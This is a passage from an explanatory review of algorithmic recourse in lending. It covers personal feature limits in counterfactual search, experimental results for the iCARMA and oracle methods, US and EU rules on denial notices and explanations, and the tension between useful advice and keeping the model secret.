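Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that their participants weren't the rejected applicants themselves and that the data were artificial. They argue that the negative result still matters because real life involves more unknown circumstances than one timetable. This is a persuasive argument that counterfactuals can fail in this way, but it doesn't establish how often they do.

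The case for reason codes is weaker. Each course added exactly one star, so participants could turn a ranking of skills directly into a choice of courses. Loan applicants can't turn reasons into actions as easily. If the applicant with 42 points learned only that debt, income and the loan amount counted against her, she wouldn't know whether paying off $3,000 would be enough, and she could easily fall short.

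Nobody in these experiments could add the timetable as a constraint on the search. With that constraint, the search could have ruled out every plan that took three semesters and returned the one that took two. The semi-aligned results also support fitting plans to the applicant's circumstances. When one of the two counterfactuals fitted the student's situation, participants usually found it and did better than with reason codes. A lender could ask about limits first, then give several plans along with a list of the features that count. Applicants whose circumstances still ruled out every plan could at least use the list to start looking for another.

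### Effort, privacy and honest answers

Each extra question takes time, and some are intrusive. Galwaduge and Samarabandu (2026), in *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse*, count privacy concerns, lack of expertise and lack of time among the burdens of supplying more information. Their method requests missing model inputs one at a time, starting with those that add most to the explanation relative to the burden of supplying them. In their experiments, it needed substantially fewer inputs than earlier methods at similar accuracy.

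A lender could choose its questions about limits in a similar way. Suppose it already knows that the applicant can pay off $3,000 of debt and borrow $5,000 less, which gives her 14 points. To find out whether any plan works, it only has to ask whether she could earn $2,000 more. She can answer yes without revealing the most she could earn or why. But the lender would then miss the easier plan that uses a $4,000 raise, so she would have to weigh her privacy against better advice.

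Budde and colleagues suggest, as future work, conversational interfaces that could capture limits a form would miss. An applicant could explain in her own words that her employer has frozen pay until next spring, which is awkward to express as a score. The program would then have to translate her sentence into a range and a date. She should see that translation before the search begins, because misreading her sentence could do as much damage as reversing a weight.

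Budde and colleagues assume that applicants will tell the truth, because someone who misstates her limits gets advice that doesn't fit her. This is reasonable as long as advice is all she gets. They warn that the assumption may fail if public support depends on the answers, since applicants would then have a reason to exaggerate.

With her real ranges, the applicant can reach 64 points, so she needs no help. If she falsely claims that her pay is frozen, her calculated maximum falls to 56. A charity that helps people with no workable plan might then pay off about $1,340 of her debt to close the gap. The charity could ask for a letter from her employer confirming the freeze, but honest applicants would need one too, and some employers would refuse to write it.

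An applicant may also have reason to hide a real limit. Telling a lender that her pay is frozen could make her look like a riskier borrower, even if she mentions it only to get useful advice. A lender that wants frank answers would have to keep them out of its credit decisions and promise applicants that it will. Alternatively, an independent adviser with access to the model could run the search, so that her answers never reach the lender.

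## What tighter limits cost

Each time the applicant truthfully rules out a change, the advice fits her life better, but the search has fewer ways to reach 60 points. To see the effect, leave her personal ranges aside and suppose she changes her features in the mix that closes the 18-point gap over the shortest straight-line distance. That distance is her shortfall divided by the square root of the sum of the squared weights, in thousands of dollars:

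- **Income, debt and loan can change:** 18 ÷ √(2² + 3² + 1²) ≈ 4.8
- **Only debt and loan can change:** 18 ÷ √(3² + 1²) ≈ 5.7
- **Only the loan can change:** 18 ÷ √(1²) = 18

Freezing income adds less than a fifth to the distance, because debt carries more weight and can still change. Freezing debt as well more than triples the distance. *The Signed Geometry of One-Shot Recourse* (2026) shows that such limits never reduce the estimated distance to approval, even for models with curved boundaries. Whether the applicant can cover that distance depends on her range for each feature. She can reduce her loan by at most $5,000, which is not enough for approval if nothing else can change.

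### Freezing features one at a time

Budde and colleagues measured this effect across whole populations. Their main dataset, Loan, is semi-synthetic, and causal equations modeled on the German Credit dataset generate every applicant. Recourse can change four of its seven features: income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. The second dataset, Give Me Some Credit, contains data on real borrowers, but nobody knows its true causal equations. In both tests, a program randomly chose which features each person could change, and no applicants took part.

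The researchers compared two methods on the Loan data. The "oracle" uses the true equations and runs a separate grid search for each person, with 25 values per feature. iCARMA, the trained generator, approximates the equations from data. A recommendation counts as plausible if the new profile is at least as likely as the person's current one under a statistical model of the data. Cost is the size of the changes, with all features on a common scale.

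| Features each person can change | Oracle: validity | Oracle: cost | iCARMA: validity | iCARMA: plausibility | iCARMA: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 0.057 | 99.9% | 88.6% | 0.069 |
| 3 | 79.6% | 0.070 | 99.5% | 68.9% | 0.073 |
| 2 | 53.9% | 0.078 | 99.1% | 48.1% | 0.090 |
| 1 | 22.0% | 0.077 | 83.6% | 25.8% | 0.076 |

The oracle and iCARMA perform almost equally well when all four features are available. When only one is available, the oracle finds a plan for fewer than a quarter of people, while iCARMA still finds one for most. On Give Me Some Credit, random limits lowered iCARMA's validity from 88.0% to 75.3% and its plausibility from 95.6% to 88.6%.

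The results also depend on which features remain changeable. Among people with one changeable feature, the oracle found recourse for 25.9% when the program was more likely to leave income or loan amount changeable, and for 16.6% when it was more likely to leave savings or duration changeable. In the causal equations, income and loan amount affect savings and duration. A raise also increases savings, for example, so someone who can change only income still gets some help from a second feature. Training iCARMA on the same skewed limits used in the test did not improve its results.

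### Plausibility as a requirement or a penalty

The two methods differ so much because the oracle treats plausibility as a hard constraint, while iCARMA treats it as a soft one. The oracle discards every profile less likely than the person's current one. During training, iCARMA instead pays a penalty of

**λ × max(0, log p(x) − log p(x′))**

Here p(x) is the likelihood of the current profile and p(x′) is the likelihood of the new one. The penalty is zero if the new profile is at least as likely as the current one. Otherwise it grows with the difference between the two likelihoods, but the network can still produce a plan that incurs the penalty if that plan brings approval.

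Suppose the applicant can change only the loan amount, with no lower limit, and would have to borrow $2,000 instead of $20,000 to be approved. If people with her finances rarely ask for so little, the oracle would return nothing, leaving her without a plan. iCARMA could return the $2,000 loan, but that would be useless if she is buying a van.

Some of the 78% of applicants not counted in the oracle's 22.0% may therefore still have had a way to get approved. Budde and colleagues reran the oracle without the plausibility requirement.

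| Features each person can change | Plausibility required? | Validity | Plausibility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 22.0% | 100% | 0.077 |
| 1 | No | 87.6% | 25% | 0.135 |
| 2 | Yes | 53.9% | 100% | 0.078 |
| 2 | No | 99.4% | 25% | 0.096 |

When only one feature could change, most of the oracle's failures came from the plausibility requirement. With two changeable features, 53.9% of people had a plausible plan, but the lowest-cost plan was plausible for only about 25%. A search that ignores plausibility can therefore miss a realistic plan with a slightly higher cost.

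The test is also strict because it compares each new profile with the person's current one. Someone with a very common profile can fail it by moving to one that is only slightly less common.

Budde and colleagues defend plausibility because it is a proxy for what people can attain and because models are less reliable on unusual profiles. The first reason weakens once the applicant has given her own ranges, which are better evidence than the data of whether she can pay off $3,000. The second reason still holds, so a lender whose search finds only an unusual profile could show it to her with a warning, which would be more useful than telling her that nothing works.

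Exact search is also slow. The oracle has 25 values to try for each changeable feature, so four changeable features give up to 390,625 combinations. As a result, it took more than two hours, while the trained iCARMA took about ten minutes. A finer grid took too long to be practical.

### Why average cost hides the damage

In the first table, when the number of changeable features falls from two to one, more than half of the people who had a plan from the oracle lose it, but the oracle's average cost hardly changes. The average covers only valid recommendations, so it excludes anyone left without a plan.

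Suppose three applicants are 4, 10 and 18 points short and can change only their income. They need raises of $2,000, $5,000 and $9,000, with recourse costs of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, an average of 0.53. If none of them can earn more than $2,000 extra, only the first can still get the loan, and the average cost falls to 0.2 because it now covers only that applicant. A report that gave only the average would show a large improvement, even though the limit made the loan no easier for anyone to get.

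The rerun without the plausibility requirement gives a rough estimate of the costs missing from the average. With one changeable feature, the requirement excludes 65.6% of all people from the average. Their plans must have had an average cost of at least 0.15, about twice the 0.077 for those who remain. On Give Me Some Credit, iCARMA's average cost even fell from 0.579 to 0.549 under random limits, while its validity fell by almost 13 percentage points.

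A fairer comparison would give the cost for people who have a plan both before and after the limits are applied, and count everyone else separately. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026), a benchmark of advice meant to still work after a model changes, similarly argues for reporting coverage, validity, robustness and distance separately.

### Preferences that forbid nothing

Weights on difficult changes affect which plan ranks as easiest, but they don't remove any plans. Budde and colleagues randomly ranked the features by difficulty for each simulated person, then turned the ranking into weights in three ways. Linear weights rise by the same amount with each step toward the hardest feature. Concave weights rise quickly after the easiest feature, and convex weights rise mostly near the hardest. The last column for each method gives the share of people whose plan changed the feature they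 had ranked hardest.

| Limits | Weights | Oracle: validity | Oracle: hardest feature | iCARMA: validity | iCARMA: plausibility | iCARMA: hardest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking only | None | 95.9% | 61.4% | 99.9% | 88.6% | 85.2% |
| Ranking only | Concave | 95.9% | 49.2% | 99.8% | 63.1% | 4.4% |
| Ranking only | Linear | 95.9% | 44.3% | 99.6% | 53.2% | 2.9% |
| Ranking only | Convex | 95.9% | 38.7% | 99.8% | 54.1% | 4.4% |
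| Frozen features and ranking | None | 63.7% | 69.4% | 96.3% | 60.0% | 85.9% |
| Frozen features and ranking | Concave | 63.7% | 60.7% | 95.1% | 50.6% | 44.7% |
| Frozen features and ranking | Linear | 63.7% | 59.6% | 95.8% | 43.9% | 44.0% |
| Frozen features and ranking | Convex | 63.7% | 58.3% | 96.2% | 43.8% | 43.6% |

The oracle's validity is the same with and without weights, as expected. Its plans still change the hardest feature for at least 38.7% of people, probably because they have no plausible profile without that change. When people only rank features, iCARMA almost stops changing the hardest one, but the resulting profiles are more unusual, with plausibility dropping from 88.6% to between 53% and 63%.

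When the program also froze features, iCARMA's rate of changing the hardest feature rose to about 44%. Part of that increase probably comes from how the rate is measured. About a quarter of these simulated people had only one changeable feature, so any plan for them counts as changing their hardest one.

Difficulty scores from 1 to 4 gave similar results to rankings, but the shape of the weights mattered more. Without frozen features, iCARMA changed a hardest feature for 22.5% of people with concave weights, 17.8% with linear and 19.4% with convex. These rates are higher than with rankings, possibly because scores can tie, so one person may have several hardest features. Plausibility was 71.3% with concave weights, 64.6% with linear and 50.0% with convex.

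On the Give Me Some Credit dataset of real borrowers, linear weights lowered validity only slightly, from 88.0% to 86.5%. But 30% of people still got a plan that changed the feature hardest for them to change. When one feature per person was also frozen, validity fell to 73% and that share rose to 34%.

An evaluation that records people's hard limits as preferences counts plans they can't carry out as successes, so it overstates how many people a method helps.

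### Unequal limits, unequal costs

Limits also differ between groups of people, because a well-paid employee with savings usually has more room to move than someone living from one paycheck to the next. Budde and colleagues tested how such differences affect a fairness audit, again with the Loan data. They created two profiles, each with two changeable features:

- **"Privileged":** about two-thirds of these people could change income and savings. The rest could change one of those and one feature of the loan.
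- **"Non-privileged":** about two-thirds could change the loan's amount and duration. The rest could change one of those and either income or savings.

The researchers also gave each person a race at random, so race had no effect on anyone's finances or on the model's decision. They then compared three ways of assigning the profiles with a baseline in which everyone could change all four features.

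| How people got their profile | Result |
|---|---|
| Baseline, no personal limits | Women already faced higher costs and less plausible plans than men |
| At random | The gap between women and men widened |
| By income, with the top 25% "privileged" | The gap widened further, since gender and income are correlated in the data |
| By race, with 90% of white and 5% of non-white people "privileged" | Racial gaps appeared, and non-white women were worst off |

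An audit that treated all four features as changeable for everyone would have found no racial gap, because in these data race affects only what people can change. Von Kügelgen and colleagues' proof of individual fairness requires that a person and their counterfactual twin have the same actions available, and this experiment shows what can happen when they don't. In the earlier test, iCARMA found valid plans for about 99% of people with two changeable features, so leaving out those without a plan probably distorts these cost comparisons very little.

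The size of the gaps has no meaning outside the simulation, because the researchers chose the 90% and 5% themselves. They acknowledge that the setup may not match the real world. Finding out whether real groups face such gaps would require asking applicants from each group what they can change.

### Other measurements under limits

*Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* compared four methods under limits that applied to everyone in a dataset. The table shows the share of recommendations that were valid, the share that respected the limits on which features could change and in which direction, and the share of people "served", meaning those who got at least one recommendation that met every condition.

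| Method | Adult: valid | Adult: within limits | Adult: people served | German Credit: valid | German Credit: within limits | German Credit: people served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | 96.2% | 43.1% | 59.8% | 100% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| LiCE | 97.3% | 100% | 89.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.1% |
| LiCE without likelihood | 93.9% | 100% | 97.0% | 100% | 100% | 99.1% |
| Tractable recourse distributions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

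On German Credit, DiCE scores perfectly on validity but helps almost nobody. This result is extreme: Kothari and colleagues, who used other limits and models on the same dataset, found that DiCE gave forbidden advice to between 17% and 24% of denied applicants. How badly a method breaks limits depends heavily on which limits apply.

LiCE, a method unrelated to iCARMA, shows a similar tradeoff between plausibility and the share of people served. Including likelihood made its profiles on Adult far more plausible but lowered that share from 97.0% to 89.1%. Some of the loss may come from running out of time, since the LiCE paper, *Generating Likely Counterfactuals Using Sum-Product Networks* (2024), notes that the full likelihood model makes solving slow.

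The last method served everyone. This is consistent with the oracle's 22.0% because nobody in this test had personal limits, and the method favors common profiles without requiring each one to be at least as likely as the person's current profile. Of up to 10,000 random draws per person, it could keep about 18% on Adult and German Credit and 71% on Give Me Some Credit. The paper warns that this share may shrink under stricter conditions, so the method may not serve everyone if people set narrow personal ranges.

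Some limits discourage changes to a feature without blocking them. *DiCoFlex* (Furman, Marszalek and colleagues, 2025) trains a generator that accepts a "mask" of features to leave alone. Changes to masked features count heavily against an example when the program picks training examples. On the Adult dataset, masking age reduced the share of recommendations that changed it noticeably from 83.3% to 6.9%. When race and sex were both masked, 5.2% of recommendations still changed race and 4.5% changed sex. The generator takes only about 0.12 seconds for 100 people, and a lender could discard the forbidden results to avoid advising a few applicants in every hundred to change their race.

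Protecting advice against model updates also leaves less room for other limits. *ElliCE* proves that, for linear models, advice that must work for a wider set of models lies farther from the person's current profile. On FICO's home equity data, its recommendations worked for every model in one group of similar neural networks, at an average distance of 4.91. T:Rex, a competing method, gave recommendations at an average distance of 3.07, but only about 1% of them worked for the whole group.

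The test did not combine this protection with personal ranges, but the worked example shows how they could conflict. The applicant can reach at most 64 points, so a lender could offer her a plan with a safety margin of up to four points, which would raise the plan's cost from 1.1 to as much as 1.5. If the lender required a five-point margin, no plan would be available to her.

A lender can also lower the cost of recourse under these limits by changing how the model is trained. *Counterfactual Training* generates counterfactuals during training, with features such as age frozen, and trains the model so that they resemble real approved cases. It ignores any mismatch in the frozen features, so the model relies more on features that can change. Across nine datasets, this lowered the average cost of recourse with frozen features by 18%.

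The change in cost ranged from a 66% reduction on Give Me Some Credit to a 35% increase on images of handwritten digits, with an 18% increase on the credit card data. The researchers suggest that costs rose where more plausible profiles were farther away. Measured sensitivity to age rose on Give Me Some Credit, even though cost fell, and dropped to zero on the credit card data. These costs cover only valid counterfactuals, so a lender considering the method should check how many people still get one.

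### Choosing a kind of limit

A bound can be too loose or too tight, as the applicant's own ranges showed. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026), which studies models that classify a person by comparing them with examples supplied alongside the query, gives the same warning. Frozen features and weights fail in other ways.

| Kind of limit | What it guarantees | What the applicant must supply | Typical failure | When it suits |
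|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing | No plan changes the feature, if the search enforces the limit strictly | A yes or no for each feature; nothing for features frozen for everyone | Rules out small changes she could have made, and may leave no plan | Birthplace, protected attributes, and changes she cannot make at all |
| Personal range | Every value in the plan stays within her bounds | A lowest and highest value, or a list of categories | A bound that is too wide gives a plan she can't follow, and one that is too narrow hides a plan she could | Income, debt, savings and other amounts with a real limit |
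| Soft cost | Nothing about any single feature | A ranking or difficulty scores | The plan includes the change she finds hardest, or an impossible one she marked as difficult | Choosing between plans she could carry out |

A lender can let an applicant rule out a guarantor, set ranges for her income, debt and loan amount, and say which of the remaining changes she would rather avoid. If the search finds nothing within those limits, the lender should first relax its own requirements, such as plausibility or a safety margin, and tell her how that affects the advice. Only then should it ask her to reconsider any of her limits.

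## Denial notices: actual reasons and changeable ones

Recourse advice leaves out features that an applicant can't change, but a denial notice may have to name them if they led to the refusal. Cheon and colleagues describe three purposes of US denial notices: exposing discrimination, exposing errors in the data, and showing people how to get approved later. An applicant needs the lender's actual reasons, including any she can't change, to spot discrimination or an error. The third purpose requires telling her which changes within her reach would be enough for approval.

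### What a US notice must contain

A US lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires it to give her the specific principal reasons or tell her that she has a right to them. Citing internal policy or a failure to reach the required score is not enough, as the trade association America's Credit Unions points out in *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*. A lender that wrote only that the applicant had 42 points and needed 60 would therefore break the rule.

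The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) gives the details in its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender can't leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant may not see what it has to do with credit risk.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help her.
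- The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".
- If a single factor caused an automatic refusal, such as a bankruptcy or being a minor, the lender must name it.

None of these rules makes an exception for things the applicant can't change, such as a past bankruptcy. If a lawful credit score uses age and age is a principal reason for a refusal, the notice has to list age.

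The rules also don't require lenders to tell applicants how to improve. A notice can list "income" without stating how much more the applicant would need to earn, or even that she would need to earn more.

If the lender used a credit score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires it to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one is the number of credit inquiries. Those factors can't replace the principal reasons, because they explain the score and not the lender's decision.

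From January 1, 2027, banks in Colorado must show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). An applicant whose data is accurate would still not learn what to change.

### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB issued two circulars about algorithmic credit denials but withdrew both on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB (2022) confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons even if they use complex algorithms. In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB (2023) considered whether lenders that use AI could rely on the checklist in its sample forms when no item on it matched the actual reason.

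The withdrawal had little effect on what a notice must contain, because the duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B. The official interpretation has no exemption for complex models. An appendix to the regulation still states that ticking the closest item on a sample form is not enough if the lender didn't use that factor.

The July 2026 rule on disparate impact made two other principal changes to Regulation B. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), in *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions*, they concern special-purpose credit programs and statements that discourage people from applying. Neither change is about denial notices.

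### Choosing the principal reasons

Several factors usually count against an applicant, so the lender needs a way to pick the principal ones. The official interpretation allows various methods and describes two. One compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. The other uses the average among all applicants. With either method, the principal reasons are the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average.

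The table applies both methods to the applicant with 42 points. The averages are made up.

| Factor | Her points | Average at the passing mark | Difference | Average of all applicants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 80 | 90 | −10 | 78 | +2 |
| Debt | −30 | −27 | −3 | −39 | +9 |
| Credit history | 12 | 28 | −16 | 20 | −8 |
| Guarantor | 0 | 3 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| Loan amount | −20 | −34 | +14 | −26 | +6 |
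| Total | 42 | 60 | −18 | 35 | +7 |

When she is compared with applicants who barely passed, her main shortfall is her credit history, followed by her income, then her debt and lack of a guarantor. When she is compared with all applicants, her only shortfalls are her credit history and lack of a guarantor. The lender could use either list, but she can't change anything on the second, since she can't lengthen her credit history today and nobody will act as her guarantor.

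The plan that would get her the loan changes her income, debt and loan amount, and neither list of reasons matches it. Both lists leave out the loan amount because she is asking for less than the average applicant. The reasons are based on how she compares with other people, so they can differ from a plan based on what she can still change.

### Responsiveness scores

According to Cheon and colleagues, lenders typically choose the reasons with SHAP or LIME, two methods that estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction. SHAP takes the difference between a person's prediction and a baseline, such as the average prediction, and divides it among the features. For a score that adds up points, SHAP can give the same differences as the comparison with all applicants. LIME fits a simple model to the predictions for similar profiles and uses that model's weights as its estimates.

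Neither method considers whether changing a feature would help. Cheon and colleagues call the result "reasons without recourse", and they propose choosing features by their responsiveness score instead. This is the share of permitted changes to one feature that would reverse the decision:

**μ_j(x) = approved profiles in R_j(x) ÷ all profiles in R_j(x)**

R_j(x) is the set of profiles the person can reach by changing feature j, including any effects on other features. In the paper's example, a 24-year-old has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve this person with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans has a score of 2/3. Finding a guarantor always leads to approval, so that feature has a score of 1. Age is immutable and has a score of 0.

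For the applicant with 42 points, suppose the lender ignores her personal ranges and considers changes in steps of $1,000:

| Feature | Permitted changes | Changes that bring approval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Raises of up to $20,000 | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| Debt | Cuts of up to $10,000 | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| Loan amount | Cuts of up to $19,000 | 2 of 19 | 11% |
| Guarantor | Finding one | 0 of 1 | 0% |
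| Credit history | None | – | 0% |

Income ranks first partly because of the $20,000 limit. With a limit of $40,000, its score would be 80%, even though the $9,000 raise she needs would be no easier to get. The score counts every permitted change equally, so it is better for finding features that could help than for ranking them by difficulty.

Cheon and colleagues describe scores calculated with only indisputable limits as upper bounds on the true scores. That is correct for a score of zero, but a positive score can rise when limits get tighter. If the applicant can change her income only by accepting a job that pays $49,000, that one change works and the score rises from 60% to 100%.

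With her actual ranges, every score is zero, because no single change adds more than 9 points. Cheon and colleagues note that this can happen either because the person has no recourse or because they have to change several features together. Listing every profile the person can reach, as Kothari and colleagues do, would show which reason applies.

### How often standard reasons fail

Cheon and colleagues tested the standard methods, SHAP and LIME, on three lending datasets. For each person a model denied, they listed the four features with the highest scores. They also tested versions that left out features nobody can change. The table gives the share of lists on which no feature was responsive, meaning that no permitted change to any one of them would have brought approval.

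| Dataset | Model | People who could get approved by changing one feature | LIME | SHAP | LIME, changeable features only | SHAP, changeable features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | Logistic regression | 41.0% | 92.7% | 77.3% | 76.8% | 70.3% |
| HELOC | XGBoost | 25.3% | 93.2% | 82.3% | 80.0% | 79.6% |
| German Credit | Logistic regression | 74.2% | 91.7% | 100% | 59.4% | 65.1% |
| German Credit | XGBoost | 68.2% | 100% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
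| Give Me Some Credit | Logistic regression | 72.4% | 65.5% | 46.8% | 56.0% | 33.1% |
| Give Me Some Credit | XGBoost | 76.0% | 41.8% | 43.3% | 31.6% | 30.6% |

SHAP and LIME caused only some of these failures. In the first row, 59.0% of denied people had no single change that would work, so any choice of features would have failed for them. SHAP's list included a responsive feature for 22.7% of everyone denied, or a little over half of the people who had one. On German Credit with the same type of model, SHAP's list included no responsive feature for anyone, although 74.2% of denied people had one.

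Cheon and colleagues don't report immutable features separately from changeable ones that wouldn't help, but the filtered versions, which leave out immutable features, partly separate the two. Filtering helped a lot on German Credit, where people can change only 9 of the 36 features, but much less on HELOC. A lender therefore can't fix its advice just by deleting birthplace and age from the list.

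Changes that work only in combination also fail the test. The applicant with 42 points needs to change her income, debt and loan amount together, so a notice that listed exactly those three would count as a complete failure.

Naming a responsive feature can still mislead applicants who don't know how far to change it. In a further test on Give Me Some Credit, one applicant was using 99% of their available credit. XGBoost would have approved them at 66%, denied them at 55%, and approved them again at anything below 50.4%. Fewer than 7% of the SHAP and LIME lists in this test included a feature that the person could change in the expected direction to gain approval and keep it at every value past some threshold. No list consisted entirely of such features.

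Cheon and colleagues suggest replacing SHAP and LIME with responsiveness scores. They would give no explanation to applicants who can't change the decision, and alert developers or regulators instead. That would protect applicants from false hope, but a US lender can't withhold a principal reason just because it is unhelpful. Responsiveness scores are better suited to a second list, alongside the legally required reasons.

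### The European right to an explanation

EU law is more open to explanations that show how a different result was possible. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), concerned a woman whom a mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain sociodemographic data equal weight, and the score it sent her suggested very good credit.

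The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The CJEU held that this entitles them to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation is enough. But the Austrian court could accept an explanation of the extent to which different data would have led to a different result.

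This makes a counterfactual one acceptable form of explanation, but not a required one. The explanation's main purpose also differs from that of recourse, because the CJEU based the right to an explanation on people's ability to express their view and contest the decision. The Austrian court's expert listed date of birth, address and sex among the data the company should disclose. If the woman would have passed had she been ten years older, she could use that fact to contest the decision, but a search that held age fixed would not find it.

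Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people another right to an explanation when they are adversely affected by a decision that relies on a high-risk AI system, such as one used for credit scoring. The right applies even if a human made the final decision. The deployer has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but doesn't have to advise the person on how to get approved.

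It is less clear when loan applicants can use this right. Article 113 of the Act, as amended in July 2026 by Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, sets a general application date of August 2, 2026, which appears to cover Article 86. But the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk don't apply until December 2, 2027, so the right probably has little practical effect on lending before then.

If a credit check involves automated processing of personal data, the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive lets the consumer ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, state their own case and request a review of the decision. As adopted, the directive required member states to apply these rules from November 20, 2026. It doesn't require lenders to work out a plan that would lead to approval.

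### Giving applicants both lists

To make denial notices more useful, Ustun and colleagues would add a flipset, while Cheon and colleagues would change how lenders choose the features the notice names. Barocas and colleagues worry about the lender's power over what applicants hear, and that concern applies to both proposals because principal reasons and counterfactuals each mention only a few features.

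Two separate lists would reduce that power. The first would give the principal reasons for the applicant's denial: credit history, income, debt and the lack of a guarantor. The second would give the plan that fits her ranges, with a date until which the lender will honor it.

The first list is useful even when it includes things she can't change, because the lender may have recorded them wrongly. Suppose she opened a credit card seven years ago, but her file shows only three years of history. Correcting the file would add 16 points and bring her to 58, so a $1,000 raise would be enough. If the notice left out credit history because it is immutable, she would have no reason to check it.

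The second list may be empty. In that case, the lender should still give its reasons and add that no change within the applicant's stated limits would lead to approval. Otherwise, she might spend a year improving a feature on the first list and be denied again.

Lenders may worry that exact advice encourages gaming, such as borrowing from a relative to lower one's recorded debt. This worry doesn't justify hiding immutable features, which nobody can game. Applicants already learn from the principal reasons which other features count, so the plan mainly adds how much each must change. Withholding those amounts would leave honest applicants guessing. A lender that suspects gaming could instead check where the money came from.

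Disclosure of the model is a more serious concern, and Barocas and colleagues describe a tension between making explanations useful and keeping the model hidden. The applicant's original flipset shows how much a few exact numbers can reveal. It offered her three single changes: earning $9,000 more, paying off $6,000 of debt or borrowing $18,000 less. If each brings her exactly to the threshold, then

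**9 × income weight = 6 × debt weight = 18 × loan weight**

so the weights must be in the ratio 2 : 3 : 1, ignoring their signs. The fourth option was a guarantor and $3,000 more income. The guarantor must therefore be worth as much as the other $6,000 of income, or 12 points on the same scale. A competitor would need only one exact option from a second applicant with a different credit history to work out the rest of the formula.

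Real models usually have more features and curved boundaries, so copying one would take many more notices. A single plan that fits the applicant's own ranges also reveals much less than a flipset. It gives a competitor one equation with several unknown weights, and rounding the amounts up would make that equation inexact. Rounding up would also make the applicant do a little more than necessary, so the lender should keep the rounding small.

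In the EU, a company can't refuse to explain a decision simply by claiming a trade secret. Dun & Bradstreet had argued that it didn't have to tell the woman anything more because its method was a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a company making this claim must give the protected information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU held that EU law doesn't allow such a general exclusion.
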